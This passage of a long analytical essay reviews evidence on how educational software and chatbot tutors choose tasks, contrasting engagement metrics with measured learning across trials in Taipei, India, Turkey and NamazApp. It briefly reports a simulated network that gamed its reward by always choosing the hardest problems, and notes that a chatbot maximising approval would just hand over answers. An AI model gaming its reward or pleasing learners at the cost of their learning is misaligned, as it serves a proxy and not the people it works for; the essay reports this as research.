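Suppose Ruth's program can show her item A or item B. She has a 0.9 chance of finishing A, which would teach her 0.02 units, and a 0.5 chance of finishing B, which would teach her 0.10 units. Suppose too that she starts every item and learns nothing from one she leaves unfinished. Freadom's scoring then ranks A above B, although her expected learning is higher from B (0.05 units) than from A (0.018 units).

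| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement score | 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Expected learning | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 |

A program that maximises the engagement score would show her A every time. A would teach her more in total only if it kept her working through about 2.8 times as many items as she would with B (0.050 ÷ 0.018). By comparison, personalisation raised the number of stories finished in Freadom by 19%, although that trial compared two ways of choosing stories rather than easy stories with hard ones. If B takes twice as long as A, learning per minute is a fairer comparison, and A would need to keep her working only 1.4 times as long.

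The probabilities in this example are exactly right, so a better learner model would not help. More accurate predictions would only make the program choose A more reliably. Freadom's score counts every finished story equally, which is harmless if each one teaches about the same amount. The more items differ in what they teach, the more the score can mislead.

### The NamazApp experiment

*An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* (Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured both use and a form of mastery in NamazApp, which teaches beginners how to perform the Muslim prayer. Over two weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 5,751 learners to one of three kinds of recommendation: a fixed path designed by the app's team, collaborative filtering, or knowledge-based filtering, which chose items according to the outcomes they help to teach.

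| Method | Sessions per learner | Click-through rate | Average mastery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 6.16 | 0.303 | 0.390 |
| Fixed expert path | 5.63 | 0.303 | 0.464 |
| Knowledge-based filtering | 5.02 | 0.301 | 0.421 |

Learners who got recommendations from collaborative filtering came back most often but had the lowest mastery. Those on the fixed path had 9% fewer sessions and 19% higher mastery. The click-through rate, a common test of whether recommendations are relevant, was almost the same for all three methods, so developers could not have used it to detect the difference in mastery.

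How much this shows about learning depends on the mastery formula. The researchers broke the goal of praying correctly into a tree of smaller outcomes, such as performing the ritual washing, and matched each outcome to the quizzes and exercises that test it. They then calculated:

mastery of an outcome = the learner's best result on any item that tests it

total mastery = the sum of her mastery of all the outcomes

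An outcome that a learner never attempts adds nothing, so her total depends on how many outcomes she covers as well as how much she knows. If two learners know the same four topics equally well, but one takes four quizzes and the other takes only one, a score of 0.75 on every quiz gives them totals of 3.0 and 0.75. The fixed path may have led learners to take more quizzes, or quizzes on more topics, and they would then have scored higher without having learned more.

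Judging by the averages, coverage seems to have mattered a great deal. If results run from 0 to 1, an average total of 0.464 is less than full marks on a single outcome, so many learners probably took few quizzes or none. The gap of 0.074 between the fixed path and collaborative filtering could arise if seven or eight more learners in every hundred got full marks on one extra quiz.

There was also no pre-test, so someone who already knew how to pray would get full credit. The scores therefore don't measure learning gains, though this is less of a problem for comparing the three groups, because random assignment should have spread such people about evenly across them. Taking the best result also rewards repeated attempts, which should have helped the collaborative filtering group, who had the most sessions in which to try again. They still came last, which supports the researchers' view that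 expert sequencing taught more.

Askarbekuly and colleagues say that a larger and longer experiment could find statistically significant differences between the methods. Without one, the NamazApp result gives reason to doubt that more sessions mean more learning, but it does not prove that the fixed path taught more.

### Why effective practice can feel worse

The gap between engagement and learning has a psychological cause as well as an arithmetical one. Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, what they can still do later, and some conditions improve one while harming the other. If Ruth does ten sums of the same type in a row, she will get most of them right, partly because she never has to work out which method to use. If the program mixes in other types and spreads the sums over two weeks, she will make more mistakes while practising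 but will probably remember more next month.

The psychologist Robert Bjork calls such conditions "desirable difficulties". Spreading out practice helps because recalling something half forgotten strengthens the memory more than repeating something still fresh. Mixed practice makes the learner choose a method as well as carry it out. Nate Kornell, Matthew Hays and Bjork reported in 2009 that even trying and failing to recall an answer can improve later memory of it, provided the person then sees the right answer.

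These difficulties help only learners who can overcome them. If Ruth has no idea how to begin a problem, making it harder wastes her time, so maximising difficulty would be no better than maximising engagement. But a system that maximises engagement records the mistakes and abandoned exercises today, not the benefit next month, so it learns to avoid useful difficulties along with useless ones.

Asking learners whether an activity taught them something does not reliably solve the problem. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to either an active class or a lecture by an experienced and highly rated instructor, with the same content and handouts. According to ANU's *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning*, each student took part in both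 kinds of class. Students learned more in the active classes but felt that they had learned less.

Interviews suggest why. Students told the researchers that the active classes felt disjointed, that they disliked switching between group work and the instructor's feedback, and that they worried nobody would correct their mistakes (The Hechinger Report). Students avoid these discomforts in a fluent lecture. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that this could help explain why student ratings of teaching seem unrelated to how much students learn. Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning, and an app could tell them this too.

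Later studies have produced mixed results. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. Other differences between the courses might explain this association. By contrast, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, found that medical students felt they learned more in active sessions. These students already had degrees and may have been better at judging their own learning. If so, children like Ruth are probably among the learners whose opinions a recommender should trust least. But the feeling of learning isn't consistently wrong, so a designer can't simply reverse the ratings.

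### The reply that an unused tool teaches nothing

The best defence of engagement is that people learn nothing from an app they have stopped using. In the interview *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn on AI, User Motivation* (Javed, 2026), von Ahn said that staying motivated is the hardest part of learning alone. He said that learning a language reasonably well takes hundreds or even thousands of hours, and that the app competes for those hours with Instagram and TikTok. Duolingo's blog uses the slogan "they can't learn if they churn". *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement* makes a more careful version of this argument about classroom tasks. Engaging with a task does not guarantee that students will gain from it, but they will certainly gain nothing if they do not engage.

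Dropout rates are high in online education. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (Zhai, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites completion rates for large open online courses of about 6% in 2014–15 and 3% in 2017–18. A system that assumes every learner will stay to the end will therefore overestimate the value of a demanding learning path.

To include this in the invented example, suppose that each time Ruth leaves an item unfinished, there is a 0.2 chance that she gives up the program for good. The chance that she quits after any one item is then 0.02 with A and 0.10 with B. On average, she would work through 50 A items and learn 0.90 units, or 10 B items and learn 0.50 units. A is now the better item, so choosing by engagement score gives the right result.

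The result changes again if Ruth's teacher has set a lesson of 20 items and she has to do them all. She would then learn 0.36 units from A and 1.00 from B. The defence of engagement is therefore much stronger for an app that people use by choice than for a timetabled school program. It still has some force in a classroom, since a bored pupil can just guess the answers.

Zhai and colleagues show how a system can value engagement without making it the goal. In simplified form, their objective is:

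value of an item = what the learner gains from it + chance that she continues × value of what follows

The system gives credit for keeping a learner only if she has more to learn later. An easy item can still be the best choice, for example when Ruth is close to giving up, but a long run of easy items would score badly because little further learning is expected. The system also gives credit for reviewing old material, because learners can forget what they have mastered.

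Zhai and colleagues evaluated their method on 23 million learning records from 33,700 users of a language-learning platform. It outperformed other methods on course completion, final test scores and the share of material covered. However, past records do not show how learners would have responded to lessons they never received. Agrawal and colleagues ran the Freadom trial partly for this reason, and Zhai's method needs a live trial too.

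Engagement and learning can also rise together. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, three people who built the company's personalisation system, Birdbrain, write that Duolingo had often faced trade-offs between the two. Birdbrain predicts whether a learner will answer an exercise correctly, and the app uses this to set exercises at a suitable level. In controlled tests, Birdbrain raised both the time learners spent on tasks and the speed at which they reached harder material. The second measure does not test learners without the app's help, and they might have advanced faster partly because the app had matched the exercises to them. A trial in Taipei, in which greater engagement accompanied greater learning, provides stronger evidence.

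### Better proxies for learning

If developers need a measure that they can read within days, they can at least look for one that follows learning more closely. Duolingo has changed its main proxy several times. It began by counting completed sessions, which favoured short, easy ones: someone with 15 minutes a day could finish five easy lessons but only three hard ones. It then counted minutes, but a small group of very keen learners dominated the total. The company therefore tried to increase the share of people who spend at least 15 minutes a day on the app, and later gave some activities more weight than others:

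time spent learning well = minutes on the main path + 0.5 × minutes on other activities

Under this formula, 30 minutes of matching games counts as much as 15 minutes on the main path, the lessons that introduce new material. The change also affected the product. Learners had been repeating easy activities to collect points and climb the leaderboards, so Duolingo increased the points for path lessons, which added about 1.8 million minutes a day.

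This is a better proxy than the number of sessions, but it still measures time, so a dull lesson and an excellent one score the same if people spend the same number of minutes on them. Duolingo supports the metric with an outside study in which the number of lessons completed was the strongest predictor of learning gains. Keen learners complete more lessons and probably also practise more elsewhere, so the study doesn't show that an extra lesson causes much extra learning. The company also found that adding content to the path always raised the metric.

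Economists use a proxy called a "surrogate index" to predict the long-term effect of a change. The index combines several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions the method relies on. Under "surrogacy", the short-term measures have the same relationship to the long-term outcome whether or not people receive the change. Under "comparability", that relationship is also the same in the data used to build the index as in the new experiment.

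Recommenders can easily violate both. Suppose that in last year's records, pupils scored half a mark higher on the final test for each extra lesson they completed. If the company then makes its lessons easier, pupils will complete more of them, and the index will predict higher marks. But an easier lesson may raise marks by less than half a mark, or not at all.

The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together were wary of proxies built from ordinary usage records, because people with more free time use a product more both now and later. They preferred to learn from past experiments, though few companies have run enough long ones. They did find that a change that raises a measure in the short run seldom lowers it in the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

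Most of the exceptions involved quality. When Facebook switched off its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube gave less prominence to videos it classed as trashy, watch time fell by 0.5% over three weeks but had risen above that of the comparison group by three months. An educational app that judged its lessons after a fortnight could also mistake a short-term effect for a lasting one. Even the long-run results in these cases were about use and revenue. Early engagement usually predicts later engagement, but this is no evidence that either predicts learning.

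*Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data* (Gao, Leon and colleagues, 2024) tested how well proxies drawn from pupils' first two to five hours of records predicted their scores on outside tests taken months later. The data came from MATHia and i-Ready in American schools and from Can't Wait to Learn, a reading game used in Uganda. The table shows the share of the variation in test scores that the predictions accounted for. Each range covers the results from three statistical methods.

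| Information used | Can't Wait to Learn (739 pupils) | i-Ready (428 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| First hours of log data | 34–40% | 37–41% |
| Pre-test | 39–40% | 54–66% |
| Both | 42–44% | 64–66% |

A few hours of log data were about as informative as a full record, which is useful for a developer or teacher who can't wait until the end of the year. But a pre-test alone predicted results as well as the log data in Uganda and much better on i-Ready, where combining the two generally improved the prediction only slightly. The predictions were also too weak to be used to decide which pupils need help. In MATHia, 74% of the pupils predicted to fail the state test did fail, but the model identified fewer than half of all the pupils who failed.

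The most informative measures mostly captured how well pupils worked. The share of problems solved and the number of attempts per problem were often among the five best predictors, but the number of problems attempted was among them in only one of six analyses. Companies that count completed exercises may therefore be relying on a weak predictor.

Making the share of problems solved the new objective would still be a mistake. That share predicts test scores because, in ordinary use, stronger pupils solve more problems. A program that maximised it would give Ruth sums she could already do, so her success rate would rise but would no longer predict her final test score. A measure that forecasts a pupil's score well can therefore be a bad basis for choosing her next exercise.

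The safest proxy is an early test of the ability that matters. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) reanalysed a trial in which a programme for young children raised IQ at 36 months, the main outcome, by about 6.5 points. The study estimated this effect from measures available at 24 months, including a standard test of mental development. Every method it tried found a positive effect, so the researchers could have reached the right conclusion a year earlier. The conditions were favourable because the proxies were built and tested on separate parts of the same trial. Even so, the proxy that most methods relied on measured what the children could do, rather than how much they had used the programme.

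An app could follow this example by giving a random sample of learners a short quiz, without hints, a few weeks after each topic. NamazApp's map of outcomes and test items would be a good starting point. If every learner in the sample took the same quiz before and after the topic, nobody would gain an advantage by attempting more quizzes. Developers would still need to check from time to time that changes that raise quiz scores also raise results on later outside tests. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment for that purpose.

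## Choosing the next task so that learners learn more

Ruth's program has to pick her next exercise today, before a quiz next month can show whether the program taught her fractions. Selecting tasks for learning therefore depends on predictions. A selection policy needs an estimate of what she knows, a forecast of how each task would change that, and a way to compare whole sequences of tasks.

### Planning several tasks ahead

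Suppose Ruth has time for two more tasks before a test on adding fractions with different denominators. She can't add them yet, and she also lacks the skill that this depends on, equivalent fractions. The program has three kinds of task:

- The game about halves and quarters, which she has a 95% chance of getting right and which teaches her neither skill.
- An exercise on equivalent fractions, which she has a 30% chance of getting right and a 50% chance of learning from.
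- An addition exercise, which she has a 20% chance of getting right. It has a 40% chance of teaching her to add if she understands equivalent fractions, but only a 5% chance if she doesn't.

| What the program maximises | Tasks it chooses | Chance that Ruth can add fractions by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that her next answer is correct | Game, game | 0% |
| Chance that the next task teaches her to add | Addition, addition | 1 − 0.95² = 10% |
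| Chance that she can add after both tasks | Equivalent fractions, addition | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5% |

A program that maximises correct answers gives Ruth an excellent practice record but teaches her nothing. A program that maximises what she learns from the next task alone does better, but it never teaches equivalent fractions because that exercise has no immediate effect on her addition.

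A real program would have to estimate which skills Ruth lacks. It would assign probabilities to her possible states of knowledge, together called a belief, and update them after every answer. A task can then be worth setting because her answer will help the program estimate what she knows, as well as because the task teaches her something. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of hidden states, actions, the chance that each action changes the state, the evidence the program receives, and a reward for good results.

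Bayesian knowledge tracing with a mastery threshold has a simple implied reward of one point each time the estimated probability that a learner knows a skill passes 0.95. Even this reward is slightly wrong, because a model that overestimates learners' knowledge is rewarded for skills they haven't been taught.

The computation needed for planning also grows quickly with the number of problems. Four difficulty levels and 15 problems give over a billion possible sequences (4¹⁵), so practical systems simulate a sample of them instead of comparing them all.

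### Learning a policy by trying things on learners

In reinforcement learning, software improves its choices by finding out which actions lead to the most reward. Teaching was one of its earliest applications. In 1962 Richard Smallwood tested a computerised teaching machine that adjusted its choices as it gathered data from students. Ten years later the psychologist Richard Atkinson used a model of memory to decide which German words students should practise. Compared with students who practised words in random order, his students did 108% better, and students who chose their own words did 53% better.

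Bandit methods are a simpler form of reinforcement learning, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. A basic bandit estimates which option works best on average but does not account for how one task prepares a learner for the next. It is therefore better suited to choosing between two explanations of the same idea than to planning a course.

Both methods have to try uncertain options on real people. Suppose explanation A teaches 60% of learners and explanation B teaches 50%, but nobody knows this yet. If 100 learners get each one, about ten of those given B will miss a skill that A would have taught them. Thompson sampling, a common bandit method, reduces this loss by giving each option to a share of learners equal to the current probability that it is the best. After ten learners on each, with six successes for A and five for B, that probability is about two-thirds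 for A, so about a third of the next learners get the worse explanation. After 100 learners on each, with 60 and 50 successes, the share getting A rises to about 92%, so most of the learners who get the worse explanation are among the earliest.

A bandit also needs its reward soon after each choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) lists learners' hidden knowledge and delayed, noisy measures of outcomes among the main obstacles to using these methods in education. Developers are therefore tempted to reward a correct next answer. If the software chooses the help rather than the question, that reward favours help that does the work for the learner. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* notes that an online maths tutor's best single reply may be the answer itself, so the reward has to cover the whole conversation.

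### The algorithm in the Taipei trial

A recent trial in Taipei high schools tested a policy that plans several problems ahead. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that taught beginners' Python through videos, practice problems and a chatbot. An algorithm chose whether each student's next problem would be easy, medium, hard or very hard. Chung told the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that students often don't know their own level or where to push themselves, so a chatbot that only responds to questions cannot set the right difficulty for them.

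Right and wrong answers were little use as evidence because students could resubmit their code until it worked. Everyone who moved on had eventually got the problem right, and hardly anyone got it right first time. The platform instead counted attempts, using a language model to compare successive versions of a student's code and include only those that changed its logic, not its typing or layout. This filtered count explained 14% of the variation in students' results, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions.

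The algorithm's estimate of a student is the number of serious attempts she would need on a standard problem, which falls as she learns:

effort after a problem = c₂ + (effort before − c₂) × e^(−τ(1.2 + d))

Here d is the difficulty, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), τ is her learning speed, and c₂ is the effort she would still need after unlimited practice. Her effort starts each module at c₁ + c₂, so c₁ is the part that practice can remove.

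Nobody knows these three numbers for a new student. The algorithm therefore keeps candidate values fitted to earlier learners, and gives more weight to the candidates that best predict her attempts so far. The initial weights come from a separate model that uses her work in previous modules to predict whether she is a fast or slow learner. Its inputs include the quality of her chats, which is rated higher when she asks for explanations than when she asks for answers. Adding the inputs that a language model extracted from chats and code raised the AUC of the fast-or-slow prediction from 0.64 to 0.72.

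To choose a problem, the algorithm simulates 50 possible futures for each difficulty level, each up to ten problems long, and picks the level with the highest average reward. It replans after every problem.

The reward does not measure learning directly. Chung and colleagues wrote down the difficulty they thought a student should get at each stage, using their teaching experience and data from a pilot. The stage depends on how much of her removable effort remains:

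share remaining = (current effort − c₂) ÷ c₁

| Share remaining | Target difficulty |
|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | Easy |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | Medium |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | Hard |
| 0.2 or less | Very hard |

A choice that matches the target difficulty earns 1 point, minus 0.25 for each level of difference. Under these formulas, the first very hard problem should come third for a fast learner (τ = 0.5), sixth for a student with τ = 0.2, and tenth for a slow learner (τ = 0.1). The reward adjusts how fast problems get harder for each student more than it matches them to her level. The share remaining is always 1 at the start of a module, so the target begins at "easy" even for a student who already knows the material.

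It also had a flaw, which the researchers found in simulations. When they trained a neural network with the same reward, it learned to choose the hardest level every time. This strategy scores well because, under the formulas, the simulated student learns most from very hard problems, however little she knows, and never gives up. For a student with τ = 0.2, very hard problems earn only 0.25 and 0.5 points on the first two turns but full marks on the other 13, for a total of 13.75 out of 15. Chung and colleagues had to penalise the network for setting hard problems early on.

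In the same simulations, the full algorithm earned 0.942 points per problem, compared with 0.931 for a version that looked only one problem ahead and 0.935 for a version without the language model's inputs to the starting estimate. Looking further ahead probably added little because the researchers had already built a plan into the reward. The scores measure only how closely each method followed that plan, in simulations that matched the algorithm's assumptions.

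### What happened to exam scores

The five-month course ran in ten high schools in 2025. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned each student to the adaptive order or to a fixed order from easy to hard. Both groups had the same videos and chatbot, which was instructed not to give direct answers. Every student had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module, usually as part of a homework set of 15. The course ended with a two-hour handwritten exam without digital devices, and students who passed earned a certificate they could use in college applications.

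Students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher after adjustment for background, school and grade (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Before adjustment, they averaged about 35.5 out of 100, against about 31.8 for the other group. At the start, more students in the adaptive group said they had joined to learn skills for the AI era (43.5% against 32.0%), but the adjustment also covered motivation and barely changed the result.

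The main analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. The researchers excluded 94 who did not complete the exam and 29 whom proctors flagged for cheating, as their preregistered plan specified. They also excluded 154 final-year students because technical delays left the algorithm active for only about half of their shortened course. That is a reasonable ground for exclusion, and the analysis excluded similar shares of both groups overall (26.7% and 26.2%). But when the final-year students are included, the estimate falls to 0.11 SD and narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Chung and colleagues had also planned to analyse a group of university students, but delays prevented the platform from reliably delivering the adaptive order to them.

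### Six to nine months of schooling?

Chung and colleagues equate their 0.15 SD gain with "six to nine months" of schooling. They take this from World Bank estimates that students in high-performing countries gain about 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a school year:

0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5 years, and 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75 years

The arithmetic is right, but the benchmark is based on general skills that students build up over many years. Beginners in Python can improve by far more than 0.3 SD in a year of lessons because they start from almost nothing, so a gain of 0.15 SD may represent much less than six months of Python teaching. The conversion also leaves out the uncertainty in the estimate. Applying the same benchmark to the whole confidence interval gives a range from under a month to nearly a year and a half. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". It is more useful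 to describe the gain as 3.6 marks on the exam.

### Who gained

| Students | Gain from adaptive order | p-value for the gain | p-value for the difference between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 SD | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| Students with Python experience | 0.008 SD | 0.941 | |
| Lower-tier schools | 0.173 SD | 0.045 | 0.328 |
| Higher-tier schools | 0.039 SD | 0.752 | |

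The gains for beginners and for lower-tier schools are statistically significant, while the gains for the other two groups are not. Showing that the adaptive order worked better for disadvantaged students requires a separate test of the difference between groups. The paper's supplement reports those tests, and neither difference has a p-value below the 5% standard. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were really no effect. The evidence that beginners gained more is suggestive. The gap between school tiers could easily be due to chance, so the trial gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that the method may help narrow inequality between schools.

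The students were also a narrow group. They had all volunteered for an optional course, and many were highly motivated and had well-educated parents, as The Hechinger Report pointed out.

### Did engagement cause the gain?

Both groups completed almost the same number of problems. Students with the adaptive order spent about three more minutes on each one and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues conclude that the gain ran through engagement, which they measured as total time and total attempts. Their mediation analysis splits the effect on exam scores into a direct part and an indirect part:

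indirect effect = effect of the adaptive order on practice time × effect of practice time on exam score

The indirect effect through time was 0.19 SD, and a separate analysis found an indirect effect of 0.15 SD through attempts. The direct effect was close to zero in both analyses. Taken at face value, these results mean that extra practice explains the whole gain.

Random assignment makes the first term of the formula trustworthy but not the second, because nobody randomly assigned students to practise for longer. Diligent students may both practise more and do better in exams for reasons other than the extra practice. The researchers calculated that the indirect effect would disappear if unmeasured influences on practice and on exam scores had a correlation of about 0.3. A trait such as diligence could plausibly produce a correlation that large, and the researchers do not claim that the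 mediation result is necessarily causal.

Another problem is that the extra minutes may reflect harder work rather than greater engagement. The adaptive group got harder problems on average, and students had to solve each problem before they could continue. In the algorithm's model, a student of a given skill needs four times as many attempts on a very hard problem as on an easy one.

Chung and colleagues tried to rule out the explanation that harder problems alone raised scores. Among 28 pilot students who had received problems of random difficulty, they found no statistically significant effect of difficulty. But 28 students are too few to settle the question, and the estimated effect was large and very uncertain, at 0.42 SD per difficulty level with a standard error of 0.36. If that estimate were right, raising the average difficulty by about a third of a level would produce the trial's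 entire gain. Some evidence against this explanation is that harder problems in the pilot seemed to help mainly students who already knew some Python, while beginners gained most in the main trial.

The fixed order may also have been too easy. In the researchers' simulations, it has nine easy problems followed by two at each harder level. If schools used a similar order, some of the gain may have come from sparing students easy work, which a better fixed order could also do. A second comparison group with harder fixed homework would test this.

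The trial therefore shows that the adaptive order raised exam scores under these conditions, but not which part of that order was responsible. The adaptive group also spent more time on practice, about an hour per module compared with half an hour or less in the other group, according to The Hechinger Report.

### Earlier experiments on sequencing

Chung and colleagues began their survey of previous experiments with a 2019 review by Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill, which covered about 40 experiments comparing a policy based on reinforcement learning with another way of ordering tasks. The reinforcement learning policy beat every alternative in 21 experiments, showed no significant difference in ten, and did worse in only one. In the rest, results were mixed or only weaker students benefited.

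The policy's success depended heavily on the subject matter. It outperformed the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments on material such as foreign vocabulary, where items are largely independent and psychologists have good models of forgetting. When topics built on one another, as in school mathematics, no experiment found that it clearly outperformed all the alternatives. Psychologists know much less about when to return a pupil to an earlier topic than about when to repeat a word.

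Many of the positive results also came from weak comparisons. About 70% of the experiments with positive results tested the new policy only against random order or other policies with no record of success, compared with 35% of the experiments that found no effect. Three of the 15 classroom experiments found a clear overall gain. The reviewers recommended simulating a policy under several rival theories of learning before trying it on students. This catches some failures, but one of their own policies passed such a check and then did no better than the alternative in a real trial.

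Later experiments have also had mixed results. Bassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, reported favourable results for their scheduler in an online course when they considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together. The survey by Chung and colleagues describes a 2024 experiment with 265 second-grade pupils, in which a bandit algorithm led to better maths test results than an expert's sequence. Another bandit, tested on 3,602 middle school pupils, was no better than random choice at raising the accuracy of their answers. A 2024 experiment with 212 undergraduates found no significant advantage for deep reinforcement learning over presenting problems in ascending order of difficulty.

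Several large trials in that survey compare a whole product with ordinary teaching. Eedi raised maths scores in a trial with 2,901 British secondary pupils. Doodle raised English scores but not maths scores in a trial with about 1,900 children in Belize. Carnegie Learning's algebra program had mixed results among 18,700 high school students and no significant effect among 6,800 younger students. These trials provide little evidence about a product's selection policy, because its success could also come from its exercises, feedback or accompanying teacher training.

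### Mindspark and teaching at the pupil's level

Mindspark, an Indian program for maths and languages, gives pupils work at their tested level, even if that is several grades below their class. By 2024–25, more than 2,200 government schools with 266,000 students were using it, according to *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. The argument for this approach is that many pupils are far behind the official curriculum. In the schools J-PAL describes, the average eighth-grader worked at about a fourth-grade level in maths, and pupils in that grade ranged from second-grade to eighth-grade level.

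The first trial allocated free places at after-school centres in urban India by lottery. In *Disrupting Education?*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2017) found that after four and a half months, winners scored 0.36 SD higher than losers in maths and 0.22 SD higher in Hindi. The winners also got extra hours of study, so the gain is the effect of the whole programme.

A later trial moved Mindspark into the school day in Rajasthan. According to J-PAL, it covered 80 schools and about 6,500 students, and half of the schools got a Mindspark computer lab and a local person to run it. Muralidharan and Singh (2025) report in *Adapting for scale* that after 18 months, students in those schools scored 0.22 SD higher in maths and 0.20 SD higher in Hindi than students in the other schools, and calculate that they learned 50% to 66% more. The gains were in proportion to time on the platform, so they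 suggest monitoring hours of use as Mindspark expands. Hours are a sensible check on whether a school is running a program that already works, but like other measures of engagement, they are a poor goal for the program's designers.

Neither of these trials separates the effect of choosing each student's level from the effect of the rest of Mindspark. In *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, de Barros and Ganimian (2023) isolated it by giving the software to all 1,528 students in 15 Rajasthan schools and randomly assigning them either to exercises at their tested level or to exercises for their enrolled grade only. After nine months, the average difference in maths was 0.05 SD, which was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval excluded gains above 0.13 SD. Much of Mindspark's success elsewhere may therefore come from its content, feedback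 and added practice time.

The result may understate the effect of matching exercises to pupils' levels in ordinary schools, because these schools selected pupils by entrance exam and their levels probably varied less than usual. Also, 29% of the sample missed the final test, though the share was similar in both groups. Students who started in the lowest quarter scored 0.22 SD higher with exercises at their own level, although this finding is significant only at the 10% level after correcting for testing several outcomes. The gain is almost the same as for Taipei's beginners. A plausible reason is that a standard sequence is written for a typical student, so the learners furthest behind have the most to gain when software departs from it.

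## When a chatbot decides what help to give

In the Taipei trial, an algorithm picked each student's next problem, while all students could ask the same chatbot for help. The chatbot was also making recommendations, because each reply involved choosing what help to give. Older tutoring programs made this choice using an explicit model of teaching. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) notes that developers of language-model tutors mostly control it with a prompt of written instructions. The prompt and the model's training together serve as the objective and the selection policy.

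### One wrong sum, several possible replies

Suppose Ruth types into a chatbot that she got 2/5 for 1/3 + 1/2 and wants to know what is wrong. It could reply in any of these ways:

| Reply | What Ruth still has to work out |
|---|---|
| The answer, 5/6 | Nothing |
| A full solution: 1/3 is 2/6 and 1/2 is 3/6, which makes 5/6 | Why each step is allowed |
| A hint: rewrite both fractions as sixths | The conversion and the addition |
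| A question: is 2/5 bigger or smaller than 1/2? | That her answer can't be right, and why |
| A task: explain how she got 1/2 + 1/4 right | How the same method works with thirds |

Ruth would probably like the first reply best, since it finishes the exercise in seconds. But if the next sum is 1/4 + 2/3, she will write 3/7, because she still thinks she should add the tops and the bottoms. The question about 2/5 takes longer and may annoy her, but it shows her that adding a third to a half has given her less than a half, which is a good reason to doubt her method. A chatbot that maximised her approval, or the number of sums she completed, would give her the answer every time.

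A question is not always the best choice either. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on human tutors. Expert tutors often begin with indirect cues that let students correct themselves. If a student is still stuck, the tutor takes over the parts she can't yet manage, sometimes by showing her a worked example. Explanations help most when the student then puts them in her own words. So if Ruth doesn't know what a sixth is, a chatbot that only asks questions won't give her the help she needs.

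### The Turkish trial

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can reduce learning comes from a trial at a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the trial in autumn 2023 with GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old, and described it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

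Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a test without notes or laptops. Every test question closely matched a practice problem. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with one of three kinds of help:

- **Textbook and notes only.**
- **GPT Base,** which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Its prompt contained the problem, asked GPT-4 to act as a tutor, and asked it to follow the student's instructions carefully.
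- **GPT Tutor,** whose prompt also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes written by teachers. It instructed GPT-4 to give hints and never the full solution.

In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Under its prompt, GPT Tutor was to ask a student who had not started a question about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student gave the slope as 2, it was to warn her that she could not read the slope from the equation in its current form.

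| Average score out of 100 | Practice, with help | Test, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered test scores by 17% (5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 SD). GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left test scores almost unchanged. The teachers' hints therefore removed nearly all of the harm, but students learned no more with them than with a textbook.

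GPT Base probably did harm by letting students copy without thinking, rather than by misleading them with wrong answers. Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51% of the time, and most of its errors were in method. If these errors had misled students, the students should have done especially badly on the matching test questions, but the errors lowered practice scores without any detectable effect on the test. Students also failed to catch simple arithmetic errors, and their most common message was a request for the answer, which suggests they were copying.

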